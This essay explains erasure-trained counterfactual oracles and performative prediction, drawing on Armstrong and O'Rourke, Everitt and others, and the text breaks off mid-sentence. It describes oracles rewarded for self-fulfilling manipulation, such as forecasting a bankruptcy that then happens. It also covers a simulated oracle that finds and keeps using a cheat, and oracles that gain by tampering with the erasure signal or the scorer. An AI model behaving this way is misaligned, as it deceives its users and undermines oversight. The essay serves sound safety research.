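# Predictions about a world where nobody reads the answer: when they help and when they mislead

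## What an erasure-trained oracle is asked to predict

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The appeal is that a very capable system might be a useful adviser without ever having the means to act on its own.

An erasure-trained oracle earns a score only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden from everyone, so it learns to forecast what happens when nobody reads the forecast. Most of the literature calls it a counterfactual oracle. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sets out the version that later work builds on. The oracle's training signal comes entirely from the unread world, where the system erases the answer and it influences nobody, but its users live in the read world, where people see the answer and may act on it.

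### How a score can reward changing the outcome

Suppose a trader asks an oracle for the price of a share one week from now. People who learn the answer will trade on it, and their trading may falsify a prediction that would have been right had nobody heard it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem and a worse one, in which a trusted oracle predicts a bankruptcy and is scored as correct because the prediction scared off investors and made the company fail. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the starkest example, a forecast that the share will be worth zero in a week. If the forecast bankrupts the company, it scores well for accuracy because the share price then stays stable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)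 raises a similar concern over longer periods, that a system maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable.

An ordinary accuracy score gives the oracle an incentive to cause bankruptcies, even if nobody builds in that goal. This is also true of proper scoring rules, which statisticians designed to encourage honest forecasts.

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting what they really expect. The standard example is negative squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the quantity in question and o is the answer. Suppose a company's shares will trade at $2 if it loses a court case, which has a probability of 75 per cent, and at $10 if it wins. The expected price is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = $4. An answer of 4 has the lowest average squared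 error, 0.75 × 2² + 0.25 × 6² = 12. An answer of 5 averages 13, and an answer of 2, the most likely price, averages 16. Other rules can favour other answers. Gneiting (2009) explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that absolute error rewards the median, which here is $2, so anyone who wants the expectation has to choose a rule that rewards it.

These calculations treat the 75 per cent as fixed. Most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without stating it, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event.

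Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples a newspaper's AI announces a probability p of a bank run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The announced probability of a run matches the resulting true probability at only three values: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The quadratic rule scores the AI by squared error for probabilities, rescaled so that a perfect forecast scores 1. Under this rule, announcing 10 or 90 per cent scores 0.82 on average, and announcing 60 per cent scores 0.52. Announcing that a run is certain scores 0.892, more than any other forecast, although the true probability is then 94.6 per cent. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and it makes a run almost certain.

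Other scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if, when forecasts have no influence, only the honest report gets the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are situations in which exactly one forecast would come true but another scores higher. They also show that, under fairly mild smoothness conditions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never comes true exactly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that does deter it in a model with audits.

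### The erasure design, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke keep the scoring rule but change when it applies. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, which would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off after every answer, before anybody looks, would remove any gain from manipulating readers, but it would also remove any gain from being right. Occasional erasures restore the reward for being right while still giving the oracle nothing to gain from manipulating readers.

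A round goes as follows. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle produces an answer o. Then a random event E, the erasure, happens with some small probability. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If there is one, nobody ever sees o. An automatic system stores it, waits out the three months, looks up the price in a source that the designers fixed beforehand, and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S. Write I_E for a variable that equals 1 when an erasure happens and 0 when it does not. The reward is then

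R = I_E · S(F, o).

In an ordinary round, the oracle receives its reward of zero before anyone reads its answer, so nothing the readers do afterward, including letting the oracle out, can increase that reward.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the same procedure as the flip of a biased coin between a "read mode" and a "reward mode", and they draw it as a diagram whose arrows represent causes. For an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward. Read mode cuts the second link by fixing the reward at zero, and reward mode cuts the first because an answer that nobody reads can't affect the world. The oracle therefore can never influence events when doing so would increase its reward.

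The design does not limit the length of an answer. One erasure can cover many questions, with the sum of the scores as the reward. The oracle can also predict things other than numbers. To find out which of several outcomes is most likely, Armstrong and O'Rourke have the oracle name an outcome and give its probability. Under their scoring rule, a truthful report of 80 per cent gets a higher average score than a truthful report of 30 per cent, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome and giving its true probability.

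### The expectation given an erasure

Suppose this scheme is applied to the court case, with an erasure in one round out of a hundred. Suppose also that the prices of $2 and $10, and their odds, describe the unread world, and that publishing a forecast would draw in buyers and raise the expected price to $7. The $7 price never enters the score, though a trader might like to hear it, because the reward is zero for every answer in the ninety-nine rounds with readers. In the erasure round, an answer of 7 has an average squared error of 21, compared with 12 for an answer of 4. Averaged over all hundred rounds, the expected reward is −0.12 for an answer of 4 and −0.21 for an answer of 7.

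The general argument takes two steps. In the notation, E before a bracket means "the expected value of", a vertical bar means "given that", and the E after the bar is the erasure. The expected reward of an answer o is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E],

because rounds without an erasure contribute nothing. The factor P(E), the probability of an erasure, shrinks the score of every answer in the same proportion and so has no effect on which answer is best. For squared error, the average miss then splits into two parts:

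E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)².

The first part is the variance, the irreducible uncertainty about the outcome. The second part is zero when o equals E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. In the court case the sum is 12 + (4 − o)², which is smallest when o is 4.

This works only if the answer cannot shift the quantities on the right-hand side, which the second step ensures. An answer affects the share price through the people who learn of it, and in an erasure nobody does. The market is therefore the same whether the stored forecast is $4 or zero, which Armstrong and O'Rourke write as E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o. The bankruptcy forecast that scored so well under an ordinary scoring rule now scores badly, unless the company was going to fail anyway.

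The exact scoring rule also matters less during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a family of proper rules, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where F is the share price, o is the oracle's answer, and g is any strictly convex and differentiable function. Choosing g(o) = o² yields the squared-error rule plus an extra term, F². During an erasure this term makes no difference, because no answer can alter F. If the rule applied to published answers, F² would reward the oracle for driving the share price up.

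Choosing the erasures at random also matters. If they fell mainly on quiet weeks or easy questions, E(F | E) would mainly describe those. With random selection, the erased rounds differ from the rest, on average, only in having no readers. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes an erasure in machine-learning terms, as turning the current question into a training example whose correct label is produced independently of the oracle's answer. Since the oracle cannot tell beforehand which questions will become examples, good behaviour on the examples should carry over to the others.

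A reader therefore receives an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had read it. The $4 forecast in the court case estimates the price in a market where nobody sees the forecast. It may be very accurate for that market, but buyers who see it may still push the price to $7. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's own small experiment with fictional companies, the oracle's error went to zero on erased forecasts but stayed above zero on published ones.

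Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, notes that recent proposals for AI systems that only predict still recommend asking about a world where nobody reads the answer, and thinks such questions have a simple flaw. Their premise is false by the time anyone can use the answer, and the person asking knows in advance that it will be. If the outcome depends on what that person comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. The objection is sound for outcomes that depend on people's beliefs, such as a share price, but it doesn't apply to tomorrow's rain. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose asking about the world where the answer is read. Their predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, with no reward for the effects of any prediction it releases, and could then forecast those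 effects too.

### Three other formulations

Armstrong later showed that the design does not need a reward function. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), he considers a system that sees a series of observations and predicts the next one. When an erasure is due, the system receives a special message, e, at the end of its history. Its task is always to give the best prediction for a history that ends in e, whether or not the message has arrived. Write h for the history, x for the next observation, and p and p′ for any two predictions. If the set-up leaks no information, then

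P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′),

which is the earlier independence condition in another form. Armstrong finds this version easier to interpret than an ordinary predictor. An ordinary one has to find a prediction that remains correct after its own release, and without a good understanding of the world nobody can say where such a prediction might lie. The erasure version has no such loop in its definition. It also offers a diagnostic: running the system with and without the message, and comparing the two predictions, indicates how far a published prediction would shape events.

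The twin-network diagram of Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represents the counterfactual directly. It contains two copies of the world: the actual one, where people can read the answer, and one where nobody reads it. The reward depends only on the second copy. Since no path leads from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. The diagram specifies what the oracle should optimise, but not how to compute a reward from events that did not occur. Erasure is one practical solution, because it occasionally makes the world with no readers the one that actually occurs.

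Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an oracle that needs no real erasures. It chooses its answer using a planning model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, while the real users always see the answer. Users therefore lose no answers to erasure, but the learning system has a harder job, because it must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen when its records contain no blank screens. Holtman suggests that it could draw on cases where people read answers to other questions and learned nothing about the present one. This is a reasonable substitute, but the system must infer what happens when nobody reads the answer, whereas a real erasure would let it observe this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a related suggestion for models that learn to predict data, which is to ask them to simulate a world in which nobody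 sees their predictions.

Each of these versions removes the reward for steering events through a published answer, but safety also depends on conditions that the reward formula cannot guarantee. The automatic scorer must resist tampering, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, and the oracle must have no influence over the erasure signal. Under −(F − o)², an honest answer in the court case receives an average reward of −12 in an erased round and 0 in a read round, so an oracle that could affect the draw would gain by preventing erasures. With the extra F² term, the same answer receives an average of 16 in an erased round, so the oracle would gain by causing erasures.

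## How reading the answer changes the outcome

In the court case, the oracle's honest answer was $4, and buyers who saw it pushed the expected price to $7. Economists worried about this effect long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described, so theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in *Performative Prediction*, along with a 1954 reply in which Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may affect them greatly. An erasure-trained oracle learns to make private predictions, but a prediction becomes public once users see it.

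### The reaction function and the reading gap

The reaction function gives the expected outcome for each answer that someone might announce. Write r(o) for the expected outcome when people read the answer o, and c for the expected outcome in the unread world, which is E(F | E) in the earlier notation. The reading gap for the answer o is

r(o) − c.

In the court case c is $4, r(4) is $7 and the gap is $3.

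A fully trained erasure-trained oracle announces c. Its published answer misses by r(c) − c on average, so the oracle's average miss equals the reading gap. If the gap is zero, the answer is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after being announced, because r(o) = o.

Each possible answer can change the outcome by a different amount when people read it. If a forecast of $4 raises the price to $7, we can't infer from that what a forecast of $1 or $9 would do.

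The size of the gap depends partly on the audience. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that a prediction's power to change its target depends on how widely it spreads, how far people accept it and how relevant it is to them. The gap also depends on whether people can affect the outcome, as they cannot with tomorrow's rain.

The reading gap compares only averages. Researchers in performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions affect what they predict, usually use a distribution map, which assigns to each model the whole distribution of data that results when somebody uses it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank may charge risky-looking customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default,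 and applicants may rearrange their finances to get a better prediction. Reading can also leave the average unchanged but make the outcome much harder to predict. The reading gap is then zero, even though the answer is less useful than it looks.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating answers

An answer is self-fulfilling if reading it moves the expected outcome towards the answer, and self-defeating if reading it moves the expected outcome away. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

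*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes philosophy's standard example from a 1963 paper by Buck. An economist foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch so much land to other uses that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. Some self-defeating forecasts are very welcome. In Harel's real-world case, many scientists once expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organisations responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing the species as endangered.

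Harel's definition is stricter than the one above. A theory is self-defeating, relative to a group of people, if it predicted a quantity correctly earlier, the group later believes its new prediction of the same quantity, and their reaction to that belief is enough to make the new prediction false. A theory is self-fulfilling if its earlier prediction was false and its later one comes true because the group believed it.

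On either definition, an erasure-trained oracle never gives a self-fulfilling answer if its training was perfect. Its answer is already exactly right about the world where nobody reads it, so reading the answer can only leave it right or make it wrong. This holds even in a market where optimistic forecasts raise prices.

Harel also sorts reactions into three kinds. A weak reaction is predictable, and the people reacting don't want to falsify the forecast. Most of the literature deals with this kind, and the wheat growers are an example. A strong reaction is one that nobody could have predicted, as when physicists announce that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and an engineer invents a way to stop it. In a vicious reaction, people act to make the forecast wrong. If they choose last and control the outcome, no public forecast can be right.

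Grunberg and Modigliani thought vicious reactions had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms facing price controls may create shortages on purpose to discredit the official who set the price. He concedes that this would be hard to verify because the firms would hide it, so for now the idea is plausible but unconfirmed. Strong and vicious reactions still matter because in these cases either nobody can write down r(o) beforehand or no answer is self-consistent. The unread-world forecast keeps a clear meaning in both cases, such as when the asteroid would have hit if nobody had read the warning.

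### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built their small experiment around a weak reaction with a known formula. The oracle is a neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, which takes the label of one of 26 companies and outputs a predicted profit. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i earns c = 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do see it, investors and customers respond, and the company earns

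r(o) = 0.7c + 0.6o,

which is 70 per cent of what it would have earned plus 60 per cent of whatever the oracle announced. The network learns only from erased episodes, so its error vanishes there but not on published predictions.

The company would earn 6 if nobody read the answer, so the trained oracle answers 6. Publishing that answer raises the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, a reading gap of 1.8. The only self-consistent answer is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

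Armstrong and O'Rourke describe these predictions as to some extent self-confirming, because a higher forecast leads to a higher profit. But the oracle's answer of 6 is self-defeating in the sense defined above, because it would have been exactly right if nobody had read it and is 1.8 too low once read. An answer of 12 for the same company would be self-fulfilling. It would be off by 6 if nobody read it, but publishing it would raise the profit to 11.4 and reduce the error to 0.6.

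An investor who knows the formula can multiply the published 6 by 1.3 and correctly, but privately, predict a profit of 7.8. If the oracle's owner publishes 7.8, the profit rises to 8.88.

The profit formula also fixes the error that remains however long training lasts. A perfectly trained oracle announces o = c, so the published profit is 1.3c and the miss is 0.3c. Its square is 0.09c². Over the 26 companies c takes each whole value from 0 to 25 once, and the mean of c² is 5,525 / 26 = 212.5. If people ask about every company equally often, the mean squared error settles at

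0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1,

or a typical miss of about 4.4. This is a calculation from the profit formula, not a measurement from the experiment. More training can't reduce it, because the network has nothing left to learn from erased episodes.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of any model in use into two parts. One part is its error on the world before people started using it, which the model reduces by learning. The other part is the change in error caused by the model's effect on the world, which the model can reduce by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. If the world before use is the world where nobody reads the answer, erasure training scores the model only on the first part. For the fictional companies, the first part goes to zero and the second stays at 19.1. The oracle has no reason to reduce the second part by steering people.

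A more general result explains why the figure is so large. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study outcomes that equal a base value plus α times the announced prediction. They ask how much worse a model does when it is trained while people see one set of predictions and used while they see another. For squared error, their bounds give an extra loss of exactly α² times the average squared difference between the two sets. In the company experiment, α is 0.6, and silence has the same effect as publishing a forecast of half the profit, since 0.7c + 0.6 × 0.5c = c. Moving from silence to the honest answer therefore changes the effective announcement by 0.5c, and the extra loss is 0.36 × 0.25c² = 0.09c², as before. If readers responded twice as strongly to the same change, the extra loss would be four times as large.

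### Four oracles in one simulated market

The example of the companies does not show how an erasure-trained oracle compares with other designs. Armstrong later compared four designs in the same simulated world. Each oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, the outcome depends partly on x, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between x and the outcome. The average outcome is 2x + 2 for answers up to −1, x + 1 for answers between −1 and 1, and −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for answers above 1. Two answers, −2 and 4, are self-consistent.

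The outcomes also vary at random, by an amount that depends on the answer. The standard deviation is 0 for answers below −2.5, 1 for answers between −2.5 and 1, and equal to the answer above 1. Armstrong gave a perfect score to answers in a tiny region around 2.5, which represents cheating, such as tricking the users or tampering with the set-up.

The first oracle ignores its own influence and keeps announcing the average of all the outcomes it has seen. The second can choose only from the 11 whole numbers. It spends 1,000 turns trying them and then repeats whichever has done best. The third works the same way with 101 possible answers, spaced a tenth apart. The fourth is erasure-trained. In one turn out of ten, the simulation releases a zero, which Armstrong chose to stand for silence, instead of the oracle's answer, and the oracle learns only from those turns. The table gives the answer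 that each design settles on. Where runs differed, it gives the share of the 1,000 runs that settled on each answer.

| Design | Final answer | Average outcome once published | Expected squared error once published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 16 |
| | −5 (30.7%) | −8 | 9 |
| Chooses among 11 answers | −2 (50.3%) | −2 | 1 |
| | −3 (49.7%) | −4 | 1 |
| Chooses among 101 answers | 2.5 | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
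| Erasure-trained | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The erasure-trained oracle settles at 1 because releasing a zero leads to an average outcome of 0 + 1 = 1. Armstrong reports that its avoidable error in erased turns goes to zero. The last two entries in its row follow from his formula. Announcing 1 leads to an average outcome of 1 + 1 = 2, so the reading gap is 1. The expected squared error is that gap squared plus the random variance of 1, or 1² + 1 = 2.

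On published accuracy alone, the oracle with 11 answers does better than the erasure-trained one, with an expected error of 1 rather than 2. But using it requires knowing in advance that none of the 11 answers is a way of cheating. The oracle with 101 answers found the cheat and used it for the rest of the run. The erasure-trained oracle gains nothing from the cheat.

A self-consistent answer can be a very poor guide to what will happen next. In most runs, the first oracle reaches an answer of 4. When it gives that answer, outcomes average 4 but have a standard deviation of 4.

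### Why a miss is hard to interpret

Suppose a reader sees a forecast of 6 and later a profit of 7.8. The oracle may have been right about the unread world, with the reaction adding 1.8. Or the oracle may have been badly trained, the company may have been heading for 7.8 all along, and nobody paid any attention to the forecast. The two explanations fit the facts equally well. In symbols, the average miss is a sum of two terms,

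r(o) − o = (c − o) + (r(o) − c),

where the first is the oracle's mistake about the unread world and the second is the reading gap. Readers observe only the total. A forecast that comes true is no easier to interpret, because the two terms may cancel. An oracle that answered 10.5 for this company would look perfect in public and be wrong about the unread world by 4.5.

Collecting more published forecasts doesn't solve the problem. If the oracle always announces c, profits in the records are always 1.3 times the forecast. The true rule, 0.7c + 0.6o, fits those records perfectly, but so do 1.3c, under which forecasts have no effect, and 0.1c + 1.2o, under which they have twice the true effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a model's predictions follow mechanically from the facts of each case, nobody can recover the predictions' effect from the records without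 further assumptions, because cases with the same facts never received different predictions.

They also tested what happens if an analyst tries anyway. They simulated people's reactions to predictions using census data on income, then trained a second model with the first model's predictions as an extra input. When the first model's predictions were mechanical, the extra input made the second model worse at forecasting outcomes under a new set of predictions. When they contained some randomness, the second model recovered their effect and forecast well under the new set. Because the reactions were simulated, the test doesn't measure how strongly real people respond.

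### Comparing two predictions

Armstrong's comparison is one way to estimate how much reading the answer changes the outcome. It compares the oracle's predictions with and without the assumption that the answer is erased. The comparison takes little effort and needs only the oracle, and the owner can make it before publishing anything.

The difference between the two predictions does not equal the reading gap. Without the assumption that nobody reads the answer, the system looks for a self-consistent answer, one that stays correct after people read it. For the company that would earn 6 if nobody read the answer, the two predictions are 6 and 10.5 (or about 9.5, if the system allows for a one-in-ten chance of an erasure). They differ by 4.5, but publishing the answer 6 changes the profit by only 1.8, which is the reading gap. With a straight-line reaction function of slope b, the gap is the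 difference multiplied by 1 − b. Here b is 0.6, so the gap is 4.5 × 0.4 = 1.8. Someone who already knows the slope can make that correction, but finding the slope is most of the work.

When the reaction function is curved, even the direction of the estimated gap can be wrong. In the simulation with four oracles, the prediction that assumes an erasure is 1. A system that searches for a self-consistent answer might find 4 or −2, which gives an estimated gap of +3 or −3, while the true gap is +1.

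Agreement between the two predictions is better evidence. If a system that forecasts both worlds well gives the same number for both, that number is self-consistent and its reading gap is zero. But forecasting the read world well is demanding, because the system has to learn how people respond to its published answers. If it is scored on those answers, it again has an incentive to influence people.

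### Erasures as a randomised trial

The other way to estimate the average reading gap is to compare past outcomes. Erasures are random, so training an oracle on them already creates an experiment on the effect of disclosure. The estimate is the average outcome after published answers minus the average outcome after erasures.

Harel objects to definitions that depend on what would have happened if nobody had heard a prediction, because scientists can never check this. He proposes comparing a theory's predictions from before people believed it with its predictions from afterwards. If the early ones came true and the later ones failed, people's reaction to the theory is a plausible cause. He is right about single questions, since we observe a company's profit either with the forecast or without it, never both. But the weather or the law may have changed between the two periods he compares. Random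 erasure avoids this problem because erased and published questions can come from the same weeks.

How precise is the estimate? Suppose there are 1,000 episodes, 10 per cent of them erased, and that outcomes in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(1/900 + 1/100) ≈ 0.105.

A 95 per cent interval therefore extends about 0.21 on either side of the estimate. These figures match Armstrong's simulation, where outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 after both a released zero and a published 1. His gap of 1 would be easy to detect, at more than nine standard errors, but a gap of 0.1 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

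The small number of erasures limits the precision. Splitting the same 1,000 episodes evenly would reduce the standard error to 0.063. A low erasure rate is convenient for users, but it makes the reading gap slow to measure. With erasures in only one episode out of a hundred, the standard error would rise to 0.32, and getting it back to 0.105 would take about 9,100 episodes.

Real questions also differ from one another far more than this example allows. The unread profits of the 26 companies have a standard deviation of 7.5, and the published profits one of 9.75. With 900 published episodes and 100 erased ones, a plain comparison of profits has a standard error of about 0.82. That is small enough to detect the average gap of 3.75, but not to measure it very precisely. It is better to subtract the oracle's answer from each outcome first. This is valid because the oracle answers before the draw,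 so its answer cannot depend on whether an erasure follows. For a perfectly trained oracle, the subtraction reduces the standard error to about 0.075. It also separates the two causes of a miss. The average miss in erased episodes measures the oracle's error about the unread world, and the extra miss in published episodes is the gap.

The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decides which answers disappear, and everyone measures the outcomes in the same way in both groups.
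- An erased answer does not leak, and nobody replaces it with another forecast that they would not otherwise have sought.
- Episodes don't affect one another. If last week's published forecast still moves this week's price, the erased weeks are no longer free of readers' influence.
- The formula for the standard error treats episodes as independent. A thousand forecasts about shares that all fell in the same crash contain much less information than a thousand separate events.
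- The average is the quantity of interest. If reading raises half the outcomes by 2 and lowers the other half by 2, the estimated gap is zero although every answer has a large effect.

People's responses to an oracle can also change. Once traders learn how accurate it is, they may respond more strongly than they did during the trial. The kind of creative response Harel describes would not appear in any earlier data.

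*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical design similar to this trial. Its example is a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin lowers their risk. If analysts later refit the score to those women's records, the warning signs look less dangerous than they are because the doctors acted on them. The paper proposes choosing some patients at random and calculating no score for them. Their records show the risk when no score is in use, which corresponds to c.

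Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that patients who received a score and went untreated cannot stand in for this group. The same applies to oracles. Traders who saw a forecast and ignored it don't show what would have happened if nobody had read it, because they had reasons for ignoring it and other people in the market may have acted on it.

Patients without scores get less well-targeted treatment. If this group is too small, the score will be inaccurate for everyone who comes later, but if it is too large, too many people miss the score's benefit. Under some simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that this approach can keep the total loss from growing faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N. At that rate, a population 1,000 times larger has 100 times the total loss, so the loss per person falls. An oracle's owner faces a similar choice in setting the erasure rate, since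 erased answers can't be used.

Even a perfect trial of this kind measures the gap only at the answers the oracle gives. Erased and published records together would show that the company forecast to earn 6 earns 6 when the forecast is erased and 7.8 when it is published. The rules 0.7c + 0.6o, c + 0.3o and 1.3c would fit those results equally well, but they imply self-consistent answers of 10.5, about 8.6 and 7.8 respectively. To tell the rules apart, somebody has to vary the published number. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that random variation in the predictions is enough to identify their effect over the range that the variation covers. Suppose the owner added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 900 published forecasts, and outcomes varied around the true rule with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error on the slope would then be about 0.067, small enough to tell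 0.6 from 0.3.

Deliberately adding noise is harder to justify than an erasure, because people act on figures the owner has altered. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that adding noise in lending would mean setting interest rates partly at random to see who fails to repay, which current regulation doesn't allow.

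## What is still going on in the unread world

An erasure removes one answer and leaves everything else in place. Doctors still treat their patients, other forecasters still publish, and the person who asked the question still wants an answer. An accurate forecast of the unread world includes the effects of all of this, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast of a world where nobody acts.

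### Default actions and the pneumonia patients

The default action is what people would do without the oracle's answer. A flood forecast allows for the sandbags residents would put out anyway, and an epidemic projection allows for the precautions people would take anyway. A medical project from the 1990s shows that overlooking default actions can be dangerous.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, in order to find those who could safely recover at home. They had records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and any history of asthma. They built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11 per cent of the patients died,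 but among the 30 per cent or so whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5 per cent died.

One of the eight methods was a program that learns if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, 1995) penalised it more heavily for classing a patient who died as low-risk than for the opposite mistake. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules put 1,521 of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. That is 1 per cent, about the rate the project's clinicians were looking for.

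On one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Neither of these papers includes that rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports it, and its first author had worked on the original study. The 2015 paper explains that hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

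The pattern is well supported, since Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients and found it again. The explanation is less certain because none of the 46 facts recorded about each patient covers treatment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account carried by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports the doctors' explanation more tentatively. They say that hospitals probably admitted most of these patients immediately, possibly even to intensive care, and that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. In this account, fewer of them died because they reached care early and doctors then treated them aggressively as high-risk patients. Separating the two causes matters to anyone using the forecast, because a patient sent home keeps the advantage of arriving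 early but loses the benefit of aggressive treatment.

The records describe an unread world because nobody had used these models to treat the patients in them. An erasure-trained oracle would learn the same pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6 per cent of asthma patients die if they go to intensive care and 25 per cent die if they are sent home, and that a hospital sends home anyone with a forecast below 8 per cent. A perfectly trained oracle forecasts 6 per cent for an asthma patient. Doctors who read the forecast send her home, which raises her risk to 25 per cent, a reading gap of 19 percentage points. When an erasure hides the forecast, they send her to intensive care as usual, and the oracle gets the best possible expected score.

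The original researchers knew that their data had this limitation. Ambrosino and colleagues write that any model built on these records has learned the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state that using such a model to send people home assumes that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption probably fails for the asthma patients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would show whether it holds, but Cooper and colleagues reject such a trial as unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home.

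Erasure can also leave a question with no outcome to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If the default action is not to try the treatment, an erasure produces no result, and the oracle learns nothing useful. They conclude that the designers must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, which replaces the usual default action with the one the user is asking about. This is a good solution for a promising new drug, but for the asthma patients it would mean sending people home to find out whether they die.

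An easier precaution is to ask about the default action as well. In the same round, a doctor could ask for the patient's chance of dying and her chance of going to intensive care. If the answers were 6 per cent and 95 per cent, the doctor would know that the low risk may depend on the treatment. This only works for default actions that somebody thinks to ask about.

The pneumonia project faced the same difficulty. Its most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers could have corrected them for asthma, for instance by removing asthma from the data. But they decided not to use the networks on patients because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received aggressive treatment. The project instead chose logistic regression, a simpler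 method that had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma. The newer model built by Caruana and colleagues can also be inspected. In it, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to reduce the risk of death, and they suspect that aggressive treatment was again the reason. People who read an oracle's prediction as a single number can't check for such patterns.

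### Asking the question again

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to put a question to a second oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased. One of their fictional companies shows why. It earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6o if people see a forecast of o. Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the second's. The owner wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit when nobody sees either answer, which is 6. But the first oracle is scored whenever E₁ happens, whether or not the second answer is erased, so it learns E(F | E₁). The two quantities are equal only if nobody puts the question to a second oracle.

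Suppose the owner does ask again after an erasure, and the second oracle has its own one-in-ten chance of an erasure. If there is no third oracle, the second one earns a score only when nobody receives any answer, so it says 6. After E₁, then, people read a forecast of 6 nine times out of ten, which makes the profit 7.8. The rest of the time they read nothing, and the profit is 6. The first oracle's best answer is

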